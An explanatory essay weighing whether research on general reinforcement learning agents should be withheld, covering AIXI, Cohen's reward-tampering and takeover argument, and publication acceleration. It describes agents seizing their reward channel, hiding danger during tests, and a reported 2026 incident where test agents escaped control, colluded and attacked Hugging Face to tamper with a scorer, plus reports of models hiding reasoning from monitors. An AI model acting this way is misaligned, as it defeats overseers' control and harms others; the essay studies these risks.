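# Should research on general reinforcement learning agents be withheld from publication for safety?

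## What is general reinforcement learning agent research, and what would it mean to withhold it?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by having it try actions and adjusting it towards those that bring more reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. Most RL systems learn one task, such as a board game. General reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn and plan across a wide range of environments that their designers did not fix in advance. Its mathematical theory dates from around 2000, and developers now use RL as part of training the leading language models. Some AI safety researchers think that very capable general RL agents would escape human control, because an agent that maximises reward gains by taking over whatever supplies the reward. This worry has led to a proposal that, by default, researchers should not publish work that makes general RL agents more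 capable.

### The reinforcement learning loop

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares an RL agent to a dog working out which actions lead to a treat. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and a reward from its environment and responds with an action. That action alters the environment and so affects the next observation and reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) describes the aim as a policy that maximises total reward over time. The reward is a score for the agent's actions and need not indicate what the right action would have been.

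A warehouse robot is at a junction. If it turns left, it reaches a shelf at once and earns 1 point for every step it spends there. If it turns right, it earns nothing for two steps, then reaches a loading bay where it earns 10 points a step. The agent's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up reward. Turning left is better over a horizon of two steps, by 2 points to 0, but turning right is better over three, by 10 to 3, even though the warehouse hasn't changed. When a task has no natural end, designers usually give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Someone has to choose the weighting, since no single one is correct according to the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026).

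The robot starts with no information about where the points are and has to learn by trial and error. Each time it goes right, it gives up points it could have collected on the left. RL researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

### Textbook RL and general RL

Much of the standard theory makes assumptions that make that trade-off easier. Leike's (2016) doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls the usual setting narrow RL. In this setting, the environment is a Markov decision process, which means that the agent can see the current state, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. Many proofs also assume ergodicity, which roughly means that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

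These assumptions buy strong guarantees. One result that Leike cites concerns regret, the gap between the reward an agent collects and the reward the best policy would have collected. Up to logarithmic factors, a known algorithm keeps regret below a multiple of

$$dS\sqrt{At}$$

where *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *t* the number of steps taken, and *d* the "diameter", a measure of how many steps it takes to travel between states. Since √*t* grows more slowly than *t*, the loss per step shrinks towards zero.

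If the warehouse has an open stairwell, a robot that rolls into it never gets out and earns nothing from then on. The diameter becomes infinite, so the guarantee is empty. If two corridors also look the same to the robot's camera, the robot can't tell where it is from the current image alone and has to rely on its record of past turns. In general RL, the environment may contain traps like the stairwell, and the agent conditions on its whole history of actions, observations and rewards.

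Theorists can prove much less in this setting. Wyeth (2026) points out in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* that exploring enough to guarantee optimal behaviour in the limit means making catastrophic mistakes in some environments. According to Wyeth, humans get by because evolution gave us pain and disgust, which steer us away from many traps before we have tested them. Leike proves that the value of one policy, Thompson sampling, converges to that of the optimal policy. A Thompson sampling agent picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, in proportion to how probable it now seems, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. But the proof compares the agent only with the best it can do from its current position, and at the bottom of the stairwell every policy does equally well. To bound the total loss, Leike has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

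### AIXI

The reference point for the whole field is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, compare it to an idealised chess computer that thinks through every possible sequence of moves, except that AIXI also runs through every way the universe might be. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the model fits on one line:

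$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, *k* is the current step, and *m* is the agent's last step. *U* is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. Each *q* is a program that might be the agent's environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. Its length in bits is ℓ(*q*).

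The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program that reproduces a given sequence of observations and rewards. Each program has weight 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), so one extra bit of length halves its weight. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that contradict what it has already seen. The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the end of the agent's lifetime. The alternating "max" and Σ signs represent planning. At each future step, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaging over the observations and rewards that might follow. According to Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), any large finite lifetime *m* and any reasonable choice of *U* will do.

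Suppose the robot already knows about the shelf on the left, and only two programs still fit its history. In one, the loading bay on the right is empty. In the other, which is three bits longer, the bay gives 10 points a step. The longer program has an eighth of the shorter one's weight, so AIXI assigns a probability of 1 in 9 to the bay giving points. With three steps remaining, a trip to the right has an expected reward of 10/9, about 1.1 points, while staying on the left gives 3, so AIXI stays. With thirty steps remaining, staying gives 30 points, while the trip gives about 52 on average, even allowing for the six steps wasted if the bay is empty, so AIXI goes right. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because over a long enough horizon useful information increases expected reward.

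As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments when those with shorter programs get more weight. It may still do badly in a particular environment. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that you would not want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. Hibbard also reports Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can beat it in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike later showed that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, so the proof gives little reason to prefer AIXI. Leike also showed that an unlucky choice of weights makes AIXI misbehave drastically. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that point and still describes AIXI as the theoretical gold standard for a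 single general RL agent.

No computer can run AIXI, because the last sum ranges over all programs and some programs never finish. Hibbard explains the difficulty through a related task, finding the shortest program that reproduces a given history. A search may find a program that works while a shorter candidate is still running. That candidate may print the right history a second later or run forever, and no general method can tell which. Leike proved the stronger result that no procedure, even one allowed to keep revising its answer, is sure to settle on AIXI's exact choices. Such procedures do exist for agents that fall short of AIXI by an arbitrarily small margin, but they are far from practical.

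### From AIXI to language model agents

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a working approximation of AIXI that samples possible futures instead of enumerating them all. Hutter reports that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. Muehlhauser and Hibbard record that some experts doubted even then that approximating AIXI was a fruitful path to human-level AI. The field took another route, and Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, say that AIXI theory is not the main driver of modern AI.

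The other route used neural networks. DeepMind's DQN, published in 2013 and 2015, learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Leike reports that it reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, handling board positions that had never come up in its training. Both systems were RL agents, but they were narrow; AlphaGo, for example, could not play chess.

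Generality came from a different kind of training, in which developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. They then apply RL, in which the model attempts a task, a human rater or automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes text prediction as the primary training method for frontier systems, with RL still important. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) go further and class all leading language models as RL agents, though ones that a training penalty keeps close to the original text predictor.

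How close such a system comes to the general RL ideal is disputed. AIXI combines a universal predictor with a planner. Genewein and colleagues argue that training on internet-scale text can count as a rough, resource-limited version of the predictor, and that adding search and planning would supply the other part. They leave open how far current agents do this. These agents certainly have breadth. For example, Genewein and colleagues mention a port of a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also list weaknesses in learning after deployment, handling very long contexts and planning robustly.

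Two structural differences matter more for a comparison with AIXI. First, in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), Wyeth observes that RL gives a language model behaviours but no explicit plan that an outsider could inspect, whereas AIXI's planning is written into its formula. Second, a deployed model does not receive rewards as it works. Wyeth expects this second difference to fade as laboratories run models on longer tasks and keep training them along the way. The RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect a similar shift, towards agents that learn mostly from their own experience. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticises their safety plan but agrees with that forecast. If they are right, the label "general RL agent" will fit future systems better than present ones.

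### What researchers produce, and how they might withhold it

Research on these agents yields several kinds of output, and they differ in how much work they save somebody who wants to build one.

| Output | Example | What a builder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Leike's proof about Thompson sampling | A method that runs in practical time |
| Algorithms | The learning rule in DQN | Settings that work, environments, an implementation |
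| Training recipes and environments | Tuned settings; a suite of games with the score as reward | Code and computing power |
| Code | A working implementation of Veness's agent | Computing power for the training run |
| Trained weights | The finished network inside AlphaGo | Hardware to run it |

DQN illustrates the difference between describing an algorithm and explaining how to make it work. Its two new techniques were to train the network repeatedly on stored samples of past play and to measure its progress against a slightly outdated copy of its own estimates. Both can be described in a paragraph. But deep RL also depends on settings that developers fix before training starts, and Whittlestone and colleagues note that finding good ones means training many models. A developer who publishes the settings along with the idea saves everyone else from repeating that search.

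Theoretical work is the furthest from a working system, and researchers publish it freely. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for instance, describes an agent called AIQI that uses its history to predict each action's future reward directly, whereas AIXI first builds a model of its environment. It is much harder to tell whether such a paper helps anyone build anything than whether a set of model weights does.

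"Withholding" also covers a range of practices. The most drastic is not doing the research at all, so that nobody, including the researcher, learns the result. A group may instead do the work and keep it private. Conjecture, a London company working on AI alignment, has an internal policy for information hazards, which are risks from the spread of true information. The company applies the term to anything that would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and it expects some of its own alignment projects to produce such findings.

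Other forms of withholding are graded disclosure, in which an author delays a result, redacts it, or shares it only with selected people. The evaluation group Evals (now METR) used redaction when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which recounts the case, argues that the group should eventually share considerably more. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, recommends selective sharing, in which alignment researchers who trust one another exchange ideas about AI privately.

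These forms suit some outputs better than others. A developer can publish an algorithm and hold back the tuned settings. A theorem seems harder to redact, since other mathematicians can learn from the statement alone what to try to prove.

### The proposal

The proposal, put tentatively, is that researchers should not publish work that makes general RL agents more capable unless they have a good reason to. Researchers are normally expected to explain why they withheld a result, but under this rule they would instead have to explain why they want to publish it.

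The combination draws on several authors. Leake supplies the rule about publishing, but applies it to practically all AI research, arguing that one can seldom tell in advance which ideas will make things better. The reason for singling out agents comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), who hold in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that RL agents that can plan over long horizons far better than humans present particular risks. Their core proposal is to deny developers permission to build sufficiently capable agents of this sort and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. Withholding only general RL research by default is narrower than what Leake wants and much milder than a ban on building the agents.

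It is not obvious which research a withholding rule should cover. Bengio and colleagues extend their concern to long-term planning agents in general, meaning agents that choose actions for their effects over a long horizon, whether or not RL produced them. A rule that named only RL would miss equally dangerous planners built by other means. It might also cover too much. If the leading language models are RL agents, as Cohen and colleagues say, the rule, read literally, would cover much of the daily work of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models of their time), including work that makes a chatbot more polite.

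The phrase "more capable" is also hard to apply. Leike's proof that bad weights can ruin AIXI doesn't directly help anyone build a stronger agent, while the techniques in DQN clearly did. AIQI falls somewhere in between. A method that teaches an agent to avoid traps would be the hardest case, because it would make the agent both safer to run and better at collecting reward.

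## Why might this research be more dangerous than other AI research?

The main argument for singling out general RL agents is that a sufficiently capable one would have reason to take control of the channel through which it receives reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make this argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, and it doesn't depend on anyone choosing a bad reward. In a summary for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter write that people would not survive the deployment of such an agent, and that we might want to hold off on making RL agents too flexible and effective. They call for safer designs and perhaps a ban, but they do not ask researchers to stop publishing.

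### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays exactly how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box removes the usual difficulty of measuring what people value, so anything that still goes wrong must have another cause.

In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen says that a program given its goal in plain words would still need some rule for turning those words into choices of action, and that he has seen no convincing proposal for one. Language models do act on typed instructions, but developers teach them to do so partly through RL, so there is still a reward channel.

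The agent has to learn from experience what brings reward. Its past data fit both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so no amount of past data can show which hypothesis is right.

An experiment can. If the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, it receives the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. From then on it does best by maximising what the camera sees. Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends roughly on this inequality:

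$$p \cdot g \cdot N > c$$

Here *p* is the probability the agent assigns to the camera hypothesis, *g* is the extra reward per step it could get if that hypothesis is true, *N* is the number of steps it has left, and *c* is the reward it loses by running the test. As an invented example, suppose the box usually shows 0.6, so a fake 1 would add 0.4 per step, and running the test loses the agent 0.6. If *p* is 1%, the agent gains from testing when it has more than 150 steps left, and if *p* is one in a billion, it needs more than 1.5 billion steps.

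Somebody can take a piece of paper away, so an agent with a long horizon does better if nothing can ever interfere with the camera. In the interview, Cohen gives the example of an agent that can cut its risk of missing out on maximal reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million. It will do so however much energy that takes, because its reward doesn't penalize energy use. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that might damage the camera. Guarding against them could absorb all the usable energy on Earth, including what people need to live.

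The interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't rewrite its own memory to show a high reward, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that people would shut it down the next day, so it would still need to secure its position.

### What the conclusion depends on

The paper rests on six assumptions. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* goes through them and describes agents for which they might fail.

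| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | Tasks with one fixed way to earn reward, such as chess |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning something and acts accordingly | A "pessimistic" agent that Cohen designed; perhaps agents tied to an imitation of people |
| It has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis | An agent whose whole world is a chessboard |
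| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | Agents with a short horizon; agents that stop learning |
| If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the reward, some course of action probably achieves it | An agent sealed in a box together with its operator for a whole episode |
| A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker opponent when winning is possible | Cohen treats this as part of what "dangerously advanced" means |

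The top four rows of the table cover what leads an agent to tamper with its reward, and the bottom two cover what makes that tampering catastrophic. Without the bottom two, an agent that covers its own camera is a faulty product, and its operator switches it off.

Making an agent more general removes a protection that narrow agents have by default. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than "I am running on a computer on Earth, and reward comes from a memory cell that records wins", so the program would not test the more complicated one. An agent that does economically useful work in the world already has to model computers, cameras and people, so it needs little extra detail to represent the camera hypothesis.

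The same reasoning applies to individual research results. Methods for planning further ahead or learning continually after deployment bring agents closer to satisfying the assumptions, while methods that shorten an agent's horizon or make it cautious about untested actions take agents further away. A publication rule for "general RL" would cover both kinds of method.

Cohen also estimates a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by incautious developers will violate at least one of the assumptions, and he calls this generous. After adding other ways catastrophe could be avoided, he arrives at no more than a 61% chance of survival, and so at least a 39% chance of catastrophe, if someone deploys human-level AI by 2070. These are personal judgements, and he assigns 48 of the 61 percentage points to people stopping dangerous projects by law or by force, which has nothing to do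 with how RL works.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward at all?

Critics whom Cohen answers in the essay reject the argument's first step. They think reward strengthens whatever computation came before it during training, and the resulting agent may care about something other than reward. They point out that people's brains learn partly through dopamine, yet people mostly don't organise their lives around getting more of it. An agent like this would have no particular interest in where its reward comes from, so it would never run the experiment with the paper.

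Cohen gives the example of an agent that faces a series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one fifty times. To do well, it must use the first few plays to find out what scores points and the rest to score them. An agent that succeeds across many such environments must be able to investigate what produces reward and then pursue it deliberately. Cohen expects it to try the same strategy elsewhere and find that it works. He also says that people have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that did not come from past rewards, so their indifference to dopamine is little evidence about a system with no other source of goals.

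This reply is good when the agent sees its reward while it works, but weaker for current language models, which receive no reward once they are in use. A model could learn to maximize the score in tasks that have one and behave differently in ordinary conversation. Cohen gives a reason to expect the strategy to spread, but doesn't measure how far it does. If laboratories begin training models continually while they are in use, as Silver and Sutton expect, the video game example will apply better to those models.

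### Could designers give the agent a better goal?

Other researchers accept that capable agents might pursue reward, and they try to remove the agents' reason for tampering with it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes design principles for this purpose. One kind of agent evaluates possible futures with its current reward function. It gains nothing from rewriting that function, because the current version would give the rewritten future a low score.

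Cohen objects that this agent could leave the function alone and feed it false observations. Everitt and colleagues also have a remedy for that, but according to Cohen it requires an accurate model of the world written in advance. Designers can supply such a model for chess, but not for an agent that runs a company. Hutter co-authored both papers, so the disagreement is more about which assumptions hold in practice than about the mathematics.

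A more basic objection is that RL misdescribes the problem. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are, so the machine treats the person's behaviour as evidence of them. Forging that evidence would be pointless because it wouldn't change what the person wants, just as a doctor gains nothing by altering a patient's thermometer.

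Cohen replies that the evidence still has to reach the machine through something physical, such as a camera or keyboard. The machine can then again consider two hypotheses, that its goal concerns what the person wants or that it concerns what the sensors record. In 2022 Cohen and colleagues argued more generally that an agent may believe that sending the reward was what satisfied us, and that no observation can refute this.

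So an assistance game is safe only if designers can build in, before any learning, a strong presumption that the goal lies outside the machine. Cohen assumes that advanced agents are unlikely to have such a presumption, but he has not proved that it can't be built in. In the interview he considers an operator who covers the camera during training and presses a button meaning "this reward doesn't count". The agent could still hypothesize that reward is what the camera sees, with an exception for when someone is pressing the button. Enough such exceptions might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and Cohen says he would like people to look into this.

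### Short episodes and human text

One seemingly reassuring difference between real training and the box example is that developers usually train agents in episodes, which are separate attempts with an end. If the agent counts only the reward it can collect before the episode ends, *N* in the inequality above is small, and neither the experiment nor a takeover may be worth the trouble. Cohen accepts this and has designed an agent around it, but he expects many developers to want agents that plan over the long term, because those can do more. A rule against long planning horizons could in principle make this prediction wrong.

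Developers also start from a model trained on human text. The model therefore begins by imitating people, who seldom seize control of the systems that evaluate them. But it also begins with detailed knowledge of computers and scoring systems, which makes the camera hypothesis easy for it to represent.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues ask whether the penalty for moving away from the original text predictor, known as the base policy, would still preserve human-like behaviour in a much more capable agent. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

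$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_{x}\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\beta(x)}$$

π(*x*) is the probability that the RL agent produces a sequence of actions *x*, and β(*x*) is the probability that the base policy does. If the base policy would do something once in about 22,000 attempts and the agent always does it, the divergence is log 22,000, or about 10 units called nats. Anything that is impossible under the base policy has an infinite cost, which is why the measure looks safe.

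The weakness is that the base policy only imitates people. Suppose the people who supplied the training data would never press a certain red button. Limited data can't rule out that they would, so an imitator trained on it might give pressing the button a probability of one in a thousand. An RL agent that presses the button one time in a thousand receives no penalty, even though its divergence from the people themselves is infinite.

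The paper's main theorem makes this problem worse. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight, as AIXI does with environments. The proof has a simple core:

1. Take any program that imitates people well, and choose some event *E* that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until *E* happens, and from then on searches for actions that bring nearly maximal reward.
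3. Since *E* has not happened, the two programs have made the same predictions so far, and no training data can favour one over the other.
4. The second program is longer by only Δ bits, so the imitator gives it at least 2 to the power −Δ of the first program's weight.
5. When *E* occurs, the RL agent can switch to the reward-seeking behaviour for a total cost of about Δ bits, however long it then goes on.

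The extra length is

$$\Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi)$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest program that computes something. *U* is the agent's objective, which for an RL agent is just the sum of its rewards and so needs a very short program. The term *v*ξ is a number the search needs as input. It is the target level of reward multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant *d* covers the code for the search. If Δ were 30 bits, the imitator would give the altered program about a billionth of the original's weight. That sounds negligible, but the agent could exploit it for a single payment of about 21 nats.

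More training data barely helps. As more of the simple events happen, *E* has to be more complicated, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions even after extensive training.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they set up a conversation between a teacher and a student, both starting from the open language model Mixtral. They trained the teacher by RL, rewarding it according to a program's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, or word fragments. Instead of the usual penalty per token, the teacher had a strict budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

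The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and the teacher's silence left room for many replies. The 20-nat teacher used enough of its budget early on to switch to silence, and staying silent then used almost none. It also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, which made room for still more replies. The 10-nat teacher switched less consistently. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations contains a teacher who responds to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence.

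This is a small experiment, with seven training runs (one of which the authors discarded) on a single artificial task. It supports the claim that an agent can depart lastingly from human behaviour by accepting a small initial penalty. The authors acknowledge that it doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal plans are simple to describe, and the behaviour it produced, an awkward silence, is far less serious than a takeover. The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer can run. The authors argue that this ideal imitator is just an extremely careful and open-minded reasoner, so its failure should make us wary as real systems become more careful and open-minded.

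The paper also proposes a fix, which is to keep the agent close to a "pessimistic" imitator of a person. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses about the person would give it, and the remaining probability is its chance of asking the person for help. If the true model of the person is among those hypotheses, an agent kept close to the imitator won't do anything the person would never do. Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently, and staying close to it may limit how far an agent can surpass people.

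### Testing, correction and non-agentic AI

Developers may not be able to catch a dangerous agent by testing it before release. In their *Science* article, Bengio and colleagues argue that nobody should build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, because tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in them. This follows from the reward argument. A secure test wouldn't reveal the danger, because an agent that can't take control of its reward does best by behaving well. If the test is insecure, the agent may be able to take control, and developers could then discover the danger too late. An agent that recognises a test also has reason to wait until it is over before trying to take control.

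Testing can still be useful on weaker agents, which may misbehave openly because they can't hide it or don't try to. But it is hard to know when an agent has become so capable that passing a test is little evidence that it is safe. Regulators would need an observable sign of this, and *Position* (2025) proposes that they look at the sequences of actions an agent carries out autonomously.

Silver and Sutton suggest a different safeguard, which is to keep adjusting the agent's reward using feedback from users. Steven Byrnes, who critiqued their plan, compares this to ordinary debugging, where developers watch an agent, notice bad behaviour and change its reward. Debugging works as long as the agent cannot hide the behaviour or prevent the change. A capable agent could have reason to do both, because a new reward might steer it away from what it currently pursues.

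The other option is to get the benefits of advanced AI without building agents. Bengio, Cohen and others have proposed a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would develop explanations of what it observes and answer questions with probabilities. It would not choose actions to bring about future outcomes, so it should have no use for control over a reward channel. It could help researchers and estimate whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. If this worked, the world would lose less by holding back research on general agents. But a short program could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer.

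### The evidence from 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers the technical reports that OpenAI and two independent research groups published in August. The agents had been working on a cybersecurity benchmark where they had to exploit software flaws, and an automatic scorer checked whether they succeeded.

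METR (2026), which investigated the break-in with the safety group Redwood Research, found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked. The Decoder, following OpenAI's account, had described the break-in in July as a theft of answers. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn about the scorer so that they could trick or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure the agents could share.

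Much of this resembles the box and the camera. The agents formed hypotheses about what produced a passing score, tested them, and tried to interfere with the process. This is also some evidence that agents can be dangerous even if reward does not become their goal. A benchmark score isn't a training reward unless the developer trains on it, so the agents may have had only a learned habit of seeking high scores, without having reward itself as a goal, and they still attacked another company's systems.

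But the 2022 argument doesn't easily explain why some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own task so that the others could learn from the result. An agent that maximises only its own reward has no obvious reason to do that. The published findings also don't describe any attempt to keep permanent control of the scorer, which is the step that makes the theoretical agent so dangerous. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They hid evidence of cheating largely because they believed, wrongly, that the scorer would fail them for it.

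The investigation also can't establish how much RL contributed to the incident. It covered only what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, for roughly one week in July. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, which outsiders can't study freely. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigators to ask what "motives" drive incidents like this and how they arise from training and deployment. A simple misunderstanding of the task is not a very likely explanation, though. In evaluations the year before, METR (2025) found that models engaged in reward hacking even when they recognised that it was contrary to what users intended.

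*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The report describes RL as a main cause of rapid progress and a source of danger, because more capable systems get better at gaming their rewards, even bypassing safety guardrails when that raises the score. Some sources also said that the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. If so, the problem with testing that Bengio and colleagues foresaw has begun to appear.

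The claim about rewards is weaker evidence than the July transcripts because Mills cites anonymous sources and gives no model name or measurement. Insiders also disagree about whether the problem has a technical solution. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The July attack supports this, since the model mainly responsible had never been released.

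## How much does publication speed up the builders of powerful agents?

Withholding a paper delays dangerous agents only if the people who could build them lack the result, would not soon find it themselves, and would finish later without it. The product of three numbers gives a rough measure of counterfactual acceleration, which is how much sooner a capability arrives because somebody published a result:

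$$\text{acceleration} = p \times T \times w$$

Here *p* is the chance that frontier developers lack the result, *T* is the number of months until they would find it anyway, and *w* is how many months sooner dangerous agents arrive for each month of earlier access.

Two invented cases show how widely the answer can vary. Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers lack a certain theorem about exploration, they would find it within six months, and each month of earlier access brings dangerous agents forward by 0.02 months. Publishing the theorem then brings those agents forward by an expected 0.2 × 6 × 0.02 = 0.024 months, or less than a day. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that developers lack a certain training recipe, they would need a year to find it, and each month of earlier access brings dangerous agents forward by 0.2 months because developers could use the recipe at once. Publishing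 it then brings those agents forward by an expected 0.9 × 12 × 0.2 = 2.16 months, or about nine weeks.

The formula treats all frontier developers as one and ignores any connection between the three numbers. It also covers only one result at a time. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) warns that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own contribution as negligible, the contributions would quickly add up. Ninety theorems like the invented theorem would speed up developers as much as the recipe, provided their effects didn't overlap. This is a reason to judge a publication rule by its effect on a whole field, even when each paper seems harmless.

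Nobody can observe the three numbers directly, since the same result can't be both published and withheld for comparison. The closest thing to an experiment began in September 2024, when OpenAI released a model trained with a new RL method without publishing the method.

### o1 and its imitators

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduces o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On that year's AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high school students, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. OpenAI attributed the improvement to large-scale RL but did not describe the algorithm, the reward or the training data. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason.

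Rivals still learned that RL on chains of thought worked at scale, and OpenAI's graphs showed accuracy rising smoothly both with more RL and with more time to think about each question. Knowing that a method works removes much of the risk of searching for it. Rivals could also learn from the product itself by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) claimed in its subtitle to have surpassed o1-preview, the early public version, through "simple distillation".

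The first part of that project, *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), had appeared in October, about a month after o1. It criticized OpenAI's lack of transparency and said that matching o1 was not its main goal because so little information was available. By November, the second part could compare attempts from several other groups, including k0Math, Skywork O1 and DeepSeek-R1-Lite. It scored most of them for transparency, giving itself the full 79 points, k0Math 16 and Skywork O1 none. Several groups were therefore looking for the same method while sharing little about it with one another.

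DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its full model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025 and published the method with it. The full model came out four months after o1, and the Lite version about two months after o1. *T* was therefore at most a few months for one well-equipped rival that knew the method existed.

This is weaker evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had announced nothing. DeepSeek may already have been well on its way, since it had published the RL algorithm behind R1 earlier in 2024. It may also have had some unintended help in rediscovering OpenAI's approach. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), some of the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately include such text in the final phase of that training, but the base model may have picked up some of OpenAI's knowledge indirectly.

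### What DeepSeek disclosed

R1's algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and a program scores each answer. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of the push for answer *i* is its "advantage":

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

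where *r* is the reward, *G* the number of answers and "std" the standard deviation. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Without the group, the trainer would need some other estimate of how well the model should have done. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network to supply it, usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO saves that memory and computing power.

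DeepSeek used simple rules to reward its model. Solutions to mathematics and code problems scored 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. A second rule rewarded the model for separating its reasoning from its answer. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to score the output because it had seen models learn to exploit such networks during large-scale RL. It also skipped the usual first stage, in which a model imitates worked examples written by people, because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

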